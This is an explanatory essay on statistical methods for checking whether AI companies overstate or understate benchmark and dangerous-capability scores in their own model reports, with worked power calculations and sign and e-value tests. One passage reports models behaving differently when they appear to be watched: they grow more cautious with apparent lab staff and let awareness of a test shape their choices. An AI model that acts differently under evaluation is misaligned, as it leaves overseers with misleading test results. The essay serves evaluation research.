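# Can outside scrutiny detect or deter biased self-assessment by frontier AI companies?

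## How outsiders can test AI companies' reports on their own models

A model report, also called a system card or model card, is a document an AI company publishes with a new model to explain how it tested the model and interpreted the results. The report is a self-assessment, because the company that trained the model also chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the scores mean. An outsider who doubts its conclusions usually has only the published numbers to work with.

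Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. One long chapter gives scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, in coding, mathematics, law and medicine. Other chapters cover dangers, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Outside testers also tried several versions of the model, and their findings feed into the launch decision, but Anthropic makes that decision and writes the text. For rival models, Anthropic mostly reprints scores from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so its comparisons can rely on other companies' self-assessments.

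These numbers can affect whether a company adds safeguards to a model or withholds it. Many frontier companies, those with models at or near the top of the field, have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will take one of these steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains how test results feed into such policies. For example, if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that the company already considers safe, the company may infer that the new one is safe too. Crossing a threshold is burdensome for a company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted the stored model, monitored every run in which the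 model used tools and restricted its early use by staff because it might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. The summaries can appear in a system card, but the developers still write them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a way to verify the developers' claims.

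### Which way a company would want to err

Companies use capability scores to sell their models, so they gain when an advertised benchmark score is too high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, for example, advertises 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. The incentive is reversed for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score can mean delay, extra safeguards and fewer customers. Outsiders checking for bias therefore have to decide beforehand whether to look for overstated or understated scores.

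A high score on a cyber capability test is both a warning and a selling point, so it is hard to say whether a company is more tempted to overstate or understate it. Anthropic's September system card includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws, among its evaluations of cyber risk. OpenAI reports a 100% score on the same test in its launch announcement, alongside its mathematics results.

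Companies do disclose some awkward results. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it says it cannot be fully sure that they can. But in both cases the company had safeguards ready and could launch anyway. Anthropic's judgement about the next threshold up is more telling. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

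Self-assessment can be biased without bad faith. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, acknowledges that a company's own testers have better access to the relevant material and, at the time, had more mature methods than outsiders. It also warns that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves. This can happen when safety teams are pressured to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date, as Brundage and colleagues describe.

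### Four sources of one misleading number

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a virology test when fair testing would have given 70%. Someone may have fabricated the figure. This is the clearest of the four cases, and the only one in which the published number doesn't match any test anyone ran.

The company may instead have reported selectively. Suppose it tries ten set-ups, the model is equally good in all of them, and chance alone moves each score by about 3 points. On average, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points below the true value, and the highest about 4.6 points above it. The company can publish whichever score suits it without reporting a false number. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Even *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for putting published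 results into one format, leaves out decisions that developers made before a run.

A low score may reflect a weak model or a weak attempt to test it, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, points out. Testers use prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluator METR in which, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed results far more than differences between model versions. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also do badly on a test made of them, so Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without that training. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies elicit too little and so underestimate their models, and that they share too little for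 outsiders to tell how much this matters.

Companies' reports also contain mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a list of corrections within two days, including corrections to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Such errors should fall in both directions and roughly cancel over many reports, but they may not if staff check disappointing scores more carefully than pleasing ones, as people seem naturally inclined to do.

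Reporting bias is the systematic gap between what a company reports and what fair testing would have shown, whatever the cause. Statistics can at best reveal the gap, not its cause. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues that exaggeration need not involve deceit, because a model's performance is difficult to measure. Its example is PaLM, an older Google model whose published results made it look better than it proved in use. One reason was that PaLM often did worse when a prompt asked it to reason in steps, whereas most models do better.

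### What a forensic test looks for

Auditors with inside access could settle much of this, and Brundage and colleagues want them to have it. But they judge the two most demanding of their four audit levels infeasible for now, and only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception. Meanwhile, outsiders can run forensic tests, which look for signs of bias in the published results alone or by comparing them with new results.

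The most direct check is to have someone independent of the company give the same test to the same model and compare the two scores. Outsiders can also look for results that cluster just below a threshold, which honest scores would not do. They can check whether the reported numbers can all be true at once. For example, a model cannot score 85% on a single run of a ten-question test. Finally, they can extend the trend of earlier models and see whether a new score departs from it in a direction that is suspiciously convenient for the company.

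Outsiders can check whether scores cluster just below a threshold only if the threshold is a number, and many are stated in words. Anthropic's card gives some numerical thresholds. It counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But the threshold for novel weapons depends on whether the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, which would let outsiders apply this test to them.

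### How strong a test is: the coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to test whether it is biased. The null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the test tries to rule out, is that the coin is fair. For a model report, it is that the company reported fairly. A fair coin will often give four or six heads, and the standard error measures how far a result typically differs from the true value by chance. For the share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin, it is the square root of 0.25/n, or about 16 percentage points for ten tosses.

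The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags a fair coin, and by convention researchers keep it at or below 5%. With ten tosses, they can therefore call the coin biased only if at least nine land the same way, which happens with a fair coin 2.1% of the time. Lowering the threshold to eight would raise the rate to 10.9%.

Power is the probability that a test flags a real bias of a given size. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a ten-toss test will detect the bias in only about 5% of attempts, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the coin is fair. With 1,000 tosses, the standard error falls to 1.6 percentage points, the threshold for flagging a bias becomes at least 532 tosses landing the same way, and the test detects this coin's bias almost every time.

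It helps to turn this round and ask for the smallest detectable bias, the smallest that a test would flag with 80% power. A two-sided test, which looks for bias in either direction, keeps its false-positive rate at 5% by flagging results more than 1.96 standard errors from the innocent value. A true bias of exactly 1.96 standard errors would clear that bar only half the time, since chance pulls the result down as often as it pushes it up. To clear it 80% of the time the bias has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. Hence the rule:

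smallest detectable bias ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With 1,000 tosses, the smallest bias the test can reliably detect is 4.4 percentage points, which means a coin that lands heads 54.4% of the time. With ten tosses, it is 44 points, or heads 94% of the time. (The approximation is rough with so few tosses, and the exact calculation gives 92%.) Detecting a bias one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many tosses.

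By the same arithmetic, the error rate of a re-run check depends on which questions the evaluator uses. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submitted results and flag any that fall outside the reported confidence interval, the range that allows for chance. If the interval is the usual 95% one and the re-run uses an equal number of fresh questions, the evaluator would flag about one honest report in six, because both scores carry noise. The proposal instead has the evaluator repeat the original test, which removes the noise from the choice of questions. An interval that still allows for that noise is then too wide, so the check can miss real gaps between the reported and re-run scores.

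### Few models, no true score, different methods

AI companies release few models, which limits how small a bias outsiders can detect by re-running tests. If chance moves the gap between a company's score and a re-run by 4 points per model, the smallest detectable average bias is about 6.5 points with three models from one company. It falls to 3.2 points with one model from each of twelve companies, and to 2.1 with 28 model reports, a large sample for this field. Detecting a bias of one point would take about 125 models. Pooling companies can also hide bias at a single company, because the test measures only the average. If one of the twelve companies inflates its score by 10 points and the other eleven report honestly, the average moves by less than a point and the test will almost certainly miss it.

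Outsiders who re-run a company's test have no answer key that gives the model's real capability. Their re-run is one more measurement, with its own elicitation, and the model may behave differently for them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the research lab Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied who the user appeared to be. Models grew more cautious when they took the user for an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but forensic tests depend on interpreting small gaps. Models also notice tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the transcripts from one behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, and that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the results.

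For some thresholds, even the value being measured is in dispute. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated AI research partly because it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Two months later, METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). That estimate runs from just under a doubling to well over it, so it can't show that Anthropic misreported. Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's decision to place its next model below the threshold. On biology, he agrees with the company's verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it.

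Methods also differ between companies and from one report to the next. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. In a small example from Anthropic's September card, the company updated its version of a virology test and two of its older models swapped places. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new version. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it may well be right. But an outsider with one score from each version would have seen a model's score change although the model was the same. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports and found that they described many details of their testing inconsistently, including elicitation, so outsiders often cannot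 correct for such differences.

Some of this variation only adds random noise, which raises the smallest bias the test can detect. Constant differences are harder to deal with. If one company always allows its model more attempts than the outsiders re-running the evaluation do, the resulting gap looks just like reporting bias, and collecting more models makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

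Can outsiders detect biased self-assessment when the published numbers are so few and so noisy? Where they cannot, does their scrutiny still deter it? In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, a small chance of detection can still deter if the penalty is large enough, but AI companies employ many people who can estimate how small that chance is.

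## Eight self-reported GPQA scores checked by Epoch AI

Epoch AI (2025), a research group that runs many AI benchmarks itself, did the most direct forensic test by comparing its own GPQA Diamond scores for eight companies' models with the published scores. It titled the result *AI developers accurately report GPQA Diamond scores for recent models*. The title is fair with respect to large errors, but the check would have missed most inflation of a few points.

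GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), expert reviewers could answer these questions, but at most one non-expert in three could. Companies advertise their GPQA scores, so any temptation would be to overstate them. For each developer, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had already tested and looked up the developer's own score in release papers, blog posts or documentation. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.

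| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error | Smallest detectable inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
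| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

The first five columns come from Epoch AI's data, and the last is each standard error multiplied by 2.8. Epoch AI tested each model separately by dividing its gap by the gap's standard error. For GPT-5, that gives 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55, below the 1.96 needed to flag a model. The most extreme results were 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral, so no model came close to being flagged. Epoch AI concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare". It also found no evidence that companies had used majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

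### What the check could have caught

The test had an 80% chance of detecting an inflated score only if the company had added at least 5.6 to 9 points, depending on the model. With a standard error of 2.7, the test flags a company only if its score differs from Epoch AI's by at least 1.96 × 2.7 = 5.3 points. If a company has added 2 points, random error must add at least another 3.3, or 1.22 standard errors, for the score to be flagged as too high. That happens about 11% of the time, while an honest company is flagged 5% of the time.

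Testing seven companies (leaving out Mistral) helps only a little, and their clean results favour honesty only weakly. Assuming independent errors, all seven would pass about 70% of the time if they were honest and about 40% of the time if each had added 2 points to its score.

The evidence against large inflation is much better. If a company had added 10 points to its score, the test would have caught it at least 87% of the time for any of the eight models. Adding 1.96 standard errors to each company's gap gives a rough upper limit on how much it could have inflated its score. These limits range from 4.4 points for Grok 4 to 8.3 for Llama 4 Maverick.

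Epoch AI has found a 10-point gap for a model outside this sample. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because published scores often omit the prompt and other details. Its later check covered one model per developer, which was Opus 4.1 for Anthropic, so a matching score is little evidence that a company's other reported scores are accurate.

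### Two scores, two sets of errors

Epoch AI's test treats the company's score as exact, but that score also varies because models answer differently from one run to the next. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). If both standard errors are 2.7 points, the standard error of the gap is √(2.7² + 2.7²) = 3.8 points, and Epoch AI's test would flag about 17% of honest reports instead of 5%. Restoring the 5% rate would raise the smallest detectable inflation to 10.7 points and reduce the power to detect a 2-point inflation to about 8%.

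This correction is wrong here because the company and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions rather than each drawing their own. The noise from the choice of questions therefore cancels out of the gap between their scores.

Qwen 3's results give a rough estimate of the remaining error. For a model that answers 70.7% of the 198 questions correctly, a single run has a standard error of √(0.707 × 0.293 / 198), or 3.23 points. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which removes nearly all the variation between runs, but its standard error for Qwen 3 is still 2.7 points. Most of this error must come from the choice of questions. The variation between single runs is about √(3.23² − 2.7²) = 1.8 points. If the company ran the test once, the gap between its score and Epoch's has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

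So Epoch AI's test includes an error that cancels out and omits one that doesn't. For Qwen 3, the error that cancels out is the larger of the two, so the test is too lenient. It would flag only about one in 200 honest reports and catch a 2-point inflation about 4% of the time. A test with the right standard error could reliably detect inflation of a little over 5 points. Companies could make such comparisons more precise by publishing their results for each question.

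More runs would help too. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 if each model answers every question ten times instead of once. But extra runs can't remove score differences caused by set-up. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, one open model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, depending on the prompt and the setting for how random its answers are. Even that range was not statistically significant with so few questions.

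### The average of the seven gaps

A small bias shared by many companies is easier to see in an average. Without Mistral, the seven gaps add up to 8.0 points, so the mean is 1.14. Taking Epoch AI's standard errors at face value, the standard error of that mean is:

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 = 7.16 / 7 = 1.02

The mean is therefore only 1.1 standard errors above zero, a gap that chance could easily produce. It would have to reach 1.96 × 1.02 = 2.0 points to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. If all seven companies had inflated their scores by exactly 2 points, the mean would reach that threshold about half the time.

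However, the gaps vary much less than they would with independent errors of 2 to 3 points. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.0 point, which is further evidence that most of the error cancels. Calculated from this spread, the standard error of the mean falls to 1.0 / √7 = 0.38, and the mean is three times that. The p-value, the probability of a mean at least this far from zero if there were really no gap, is about 0.02.

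I would not put much weight on that figure, since it comes from a test chosen after seeing the data.

Putting Mistral back in lowers the mean to 0.7 points and raises the p-value to about 0.3. Still, the companies' scores may well be about a point higher than Epoch AI's.

The companies need not have inflated their scores, because Epoch AI's own may be slightly low. For example, it gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Vals AI also scored three of the models, with 85.6% for GPT-5, 88.1% for Grok 4 and 69.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the companies' figures for these three exceed Epoch AI's by 1.5 points but are within 0.1 points of Vals AI's. Epoch AI acknowledges that its check would not detect a systematic bias in its own methods.

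### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one company in five inflates its score by 2 points (an illustrative figure, since nobody knows the real share), and that an outsider tests 100 companies with 11% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, the test would flag 2.2 of the 20 companies that inflate and 4 of the 80 honest ones. An outsider who accused every flagged company would therefore be right only about a third of the time. With 80% power, 16 out of 20 flags would be correct.

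Passing the test is even less informative. Of the 93.8 companies that pass, 17.8 (19%) have inflated their scores, compared with 20% of all companies before the test. A company that knows these numbers has little to fear from adding 2 points, because doing so raises its chance of being flagged only from 5% to 11%, and if flagged, it can point out that most flags are wrong.

### Tests for selective reporting in other fields

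Low power is a familiar problem in research on p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting one with a low p-value. Outsiders look for traces of it in the p-values of many published studies. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) models two forms of it, in which researchers either stop as soon as a p-value falls below the conventional threshold of 0.05 or run every analysis and report the best result. The tests often had little power against either form, but the second was much harder to detect. Stopping at the threshold leaves a break in the distribution of p-values there, while reporting the best result shifts the whole distribution smoothly. AI companies could do either, but if they reported the best of many scores, outsiders would find no cluster at a threshold.

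Some selective reporting can't be detected from published results alone, however many there are. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) treats each published result as a true effect plus noise. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve as wide as that of the noise, and every researcher runs two analyses and reports the larger result. The published results then have exactly the same distribution as honest results from a field with larger true effects, so no test of that distribution can tell the two apart. An independent re-run avoids this problem because it measures the same model a second time.

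Even detectable selective reporting takes a lot of data to find, and Epoch AI had scores from only seven companies. Faridani analysed 19,155 results from 641 economics articles with a new test, which found distortions in all four types of study. Seven older tests found none after a standard correction for rounding. None of the tests found distortions in 17,680 results from large medical trials. Faridani then simulated selective reporting in samples of 1,500 of these trials, and only the new test had meaningful power to detect it.

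### Larger comparisons in 2026

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by Sam Donahue at the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compared more scores and found a larger gap. It matched 194 scores reported by companies with outsiders' scores for the same model and benchmark. The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

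If the matching is sound, the average gap is far too large to be chance. But Donahue took companies' scores from an aggregator and used language models to decide which entries referred to the same model and benchmark. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists high-severity problems from the project's own audit, including a bias towards versions of models that reason at length. In a matched pair it gives as an example, the company behind MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and an outsider measured 83.5%. The page wrongly calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall average. Vals AI lists a model of the same name at 59.3%, perhaps because it used a different reasoning setting. Matching the company's score with that one would have given a gap of 24 points.

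Differences in testing could also explain much of the 5 points. Epoch AI found that some services that host open models cut answers short or return nothing, which lowers an outsider's score if nobody notices. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changing the software that lets a model use tools moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. Companies are more likely than outsiders to know which software suits their models.

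*Evaluation Cards* finds that only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric, 94 had scores that differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The project doesn't report whether companies' scores tended to be higher, and its threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

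We would learn little from repeating Epoch AI's check on today's models, because they answer nearly every GPQA Diamond question correctly. The top score on Vals AI's leaderboard is 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. For a model that scores 95%, a single run has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so outsiders could reliably detect an inflated score only if the company overstated it by about 4.3 points or more, which would mean claiming over 99%.

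A company can also mislead by choosing which benchmarks to report, and re-running those benchmarks will not reveal this. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond result for its V4 Pro model. The model scored 90%, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private software engineering test, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own benchmarks before seeing the results, and on those V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

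## Pooling evidence across 28 model reports

Epoch AI compared one model from each of eight companies. An outsider who pooled more reports might find a bias too small to show up in any one of them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns AI companies' model reports into trading cards, lists 28 from April 2025 to September 2026. Nine are from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two each from Google DeepMind, Mistral and Thinking Machines, and one each from xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

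The list is an incomplete convenience sample. It leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card is more than 200 pages long, according to the software-testing firm Workroom Productions (2026). It also counts Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately, although they are the same model.

Suppose an independent evaluator re-ran the test behind one headline score from each of the 28 reports and subtracted its own result from the company's. This is a generous assumption, because outside evaluators may not have access to the full models. The Signal (2026), a daily AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic offers the unrestricted Mythos 5.1 only to verified cybersecurity and life-sciences researchers, and that OpenAI put Astra's most dangerous capabilities behind similar vetting.

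### Counting which way the gaps fall

The simplest pooled test, called a sign test, counts how many gaps favour the company, regardless of their size. A gap favours the company if its figure is higher than the evaluator's for an advertised score, or lower for a dangerous capability. If companies report fairly and the evaluator tests as well as they do, each gap should have a 50% chance of favouring the company.

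With nine reports, chance alone produces eight or more favourable gaps 2.0% of the time and seven or more 9.0% of the time. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the evaluator must therefore wait for eight. If bias makes 75% of gaps favourable, the test's power is the probability of getting at least eight:

9 × 0.75⁸ × 0.25 + 0.75⁹ = 0.30

| Reports | Favourable gaps needed | False-positive rate | Power if bias makes 75% favourable |
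|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 3 | no number is enough | – | 0% |
| Anthropic, 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 13% |
| OpenAI, 9 | 8 | 2.0% | 30% |
| All companies, 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 86% |

The last two columns assume that the reports are independent. Even under that assumption, the test can't flag seven of the nine companies individually, however biased they are, because each has three reports or fewer. An honest company with three reports would have favourable gaps in all three one time in eight. A company needs at least five reports before favourable gaps in all of them would be rare enough for the test to flag.

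If the random errors follow a bell curve, a bias that makes 75% of gaps favourable is 0.67 standard errors, or 2.7 percentage points when each gap has 4 points of noise. A test on the average gap, which uses the sizes of the gaps as well as their directions, would detect this bias about 65% of the time with nine reports and 97% with 28, provided the evaluator knew how large the noise was. The sign test doesn't require that information. A single bad comparison also distorts it less, because a 24-point gap caused by matching the wrong version of a model counts no more than a half-point gap.

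However, the sign test depends heavily on the assumption that honest gaps split evenly. Suppose the evaluator draws slightly less out of the models than the companies do, so that 60% of honest gaps favour the company. The test on 28 reports would then flag an honest industry 26% of the time. More data makes this worse, and with 100 reports the figure would be about 62%. (Six of the seven GPQA gaps favoured the company, a result that even coin tosses would match or beat 6% of the time.)

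In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) made a small comparison of this kind. They re-ran six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, on 11 tasks with about 40 plausible prompts per task. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median of the re-runs, but some scores were below it, and a few were far below anything the other prompts produced. They stress that the inflation need not be intentional, because a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. Three of the six models are different sizes of one model family, so the sample is effectively smaller than six.

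### Shared staff, code and tests

The 28 reports come from nine companies, and reports from the same company tend to share staff, test software, grading rules and standards for when to publish a result. If a company's software gives its models more time to answer than the evaluator's does, the gaps between its scores and the evaluator's may all be in the same direction even though the company reports honestly. Nine such gaps from one company would then provide little more information than one.

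The within-company correlation, ρ, measures how alike these gaps are. It is 0 if two reports from the same company are no more alike than two from different companies, and 1 if all of a company's gaps are identical. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the pooled average. If every company has m reports:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When companies have different numbers of reports, m is the sum of the squared report counts divided by the total number of reports. Here that is (9² + 7² + 3² + 2² + 2² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 28 = 5.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 3.25, so an average over the 28 reports is as precise as one over 28 / 3.25 = 8.6 independent reports.

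The true correlation is unknown. A correlation of 0.2 would leave about 15 effective reports, and 1 would leave five. Some of the loss occurs because 57% of the reports come from OpenAI and Anthropic. At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator could raise the effective number from about 9 to 12 by giving more weight to the smaller companies' reports.

The sign test is less reliable when gaps from the same company are correlated. Suppose each company has its own long-run share of favourable gaps, and these shares vary enough to produce a correlation of 0.5. A threshold of 19 favourable gaps out of 28 would then flag an honest industry 19% of the time instead of 4.4%. The evaluator would have to raise the threshold to 23 to bring that rate back below 5%, and the chance of detecting a bias that makes 75% of gaps favourable would fall from 86% to about 40%.

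Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, gives a real example of how clustering can distort a count. He sampled 40 reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and checked whether they included tests of the design choices they presented as new. Only 3 of the 27 claims in the 2025 reports (11%) came with a properly controlled comparison. But nine of the 27 claims came from one report, on LongCat-Flash, which included no such comparison for any of them. Without that report, the share would be 17%.

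To ease the shortage, the evaluator could re-run every score in each report. With 20 scores per report, 28 reports would yield 560 gaps. But these gaps would not be independent, because scores in the same report share a model, a team and a launch date. If the correlation within reports is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 560 gaps would be equivalent to about 84 independent ones. This figure does not account for what reports from the same company have in common.

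Companies also choose different tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They also point out that weighting every benchmark equally gives near-duplicates more influence. An evaluator who pooled all available gaps would therefore compare companies on different tests and count some abilities several times.

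### One shared bias or many different ones

So far the arithmetic has treated bias as something companies have in common. Fixed-effect pooling makes that assumption explicit. It supposes that every company's gap has the same true value and differs only through noise, and it estimates that value with a weighted average. If company i has an average gap gᵢ with standard error sᵢ:

pooled gap = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²

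Companies with more reports have smaller standard errors and therefore more weight, so on this list the answer would mostly describe OpenAI and Anthropic.

Random-effects pooling assumes that each company has its own true gap, and that these gaps vary around an industry average with a standard deviation of τ. The weights become 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²), so they are more equal, but the estimated average is less certain. Suppose each of nine companies has an average gap with a standard error of 2 points. Under fixed effects, the standard error of the pooled gap is 2 / √9 = 0.67 points, and the smallest detectable bias is 1.9 points. If true gaps vary between companies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is √((2² + 3²) / 9) = 1.2 points, and the smallest detectable average bias is 3.4 points.

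More reports from the same nine companies would reduce the noise in each company's average but not the variation between companies. Even with unlimited reports, the smallest detectable average bias would be 2.8 × 3 / √9 = 2.8 points. Lowering it further would require more companies, and few companies build frontier models.

Neither method helps much if some companies overstate their scores and others understate them. Suppose three companies inflate their scores by 4 points, three report accurately, and three understate theirs by 4 points because they put little effort into testing. The average bias is zero, so a pooled test will usually detect no bias, even though six of the nine companies publish misleading numbers.

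Testing how much the gaps vary between companies can reveal differences that the average hides. Cochran's Q takes each company's squared distance from the pooled gap, divides it by that company's squared standard error, and adds up the results. If nine companies shared the same true gap, Q would be about 8 on average and would exceed 15.5 only about 5% of the time. In this example it would be about 32, but that would tell the evaluator only that the companies differ. Honest differences in prompts, software and time limits would also raise Q, and to find out which company is biased, the evaluator would have to go back to each company's few reports.

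### Checking after each release

Reports arrive one at a time, and an outsider will want to look at the evidence after each one, but ordinary tests are not valid when used this way. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to stop collecting data depends on the data. Someone who looks at a growing set of results ten times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, will raise a false alarm in about 19% of cases.

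E-values solve this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that nobody can make money on average from such bets if the null is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the null.

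Suppose the outsider starts with $1 and, before each release, bets half her money at even odds that the next gap will favour the company. A favourable gap multiplies her money by 1.5 and an unfavourable one by 0.5. If the company is honest and each outcome is equally likely, her expected multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her total after every release, for as long as she likes, and accuse the company if she reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest company.

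Half is the right stake for someone who expects 75% of gaps to be favourable. The multipliers are then likelihood ratios, the probability of each outcome under bias divided by its probability under honesty: 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for a favourable gap and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for an unfavourable one. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that such a test is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's older sequential probability ratio test, provided the tester never stops early to declare the null true.

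If she is right about the 75%, her money grows by a typical factor of 1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 = 1.14 per release. At that rate, $1 becomes $20 after about 23 releases. OpenAI's nine listed reports span 17 months, or about one every two months, so building the case against it would take about four years. Anthropic's listed reports cover six separate models in five months. At that pace, building the same case would take about two years.

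Because she can look at the results whenever she likes, she needs stronger evidence than the sign test requires. Eight favourable gaps out of nine are enough for the sign test, but they leave her with 1.5⁸ × 0.5 = $12.81. If the unfavourable gap came last, she would already have passed $20 before it. Nineteen out of 28 are also enough for the sign test, but would leave her with $4.33.

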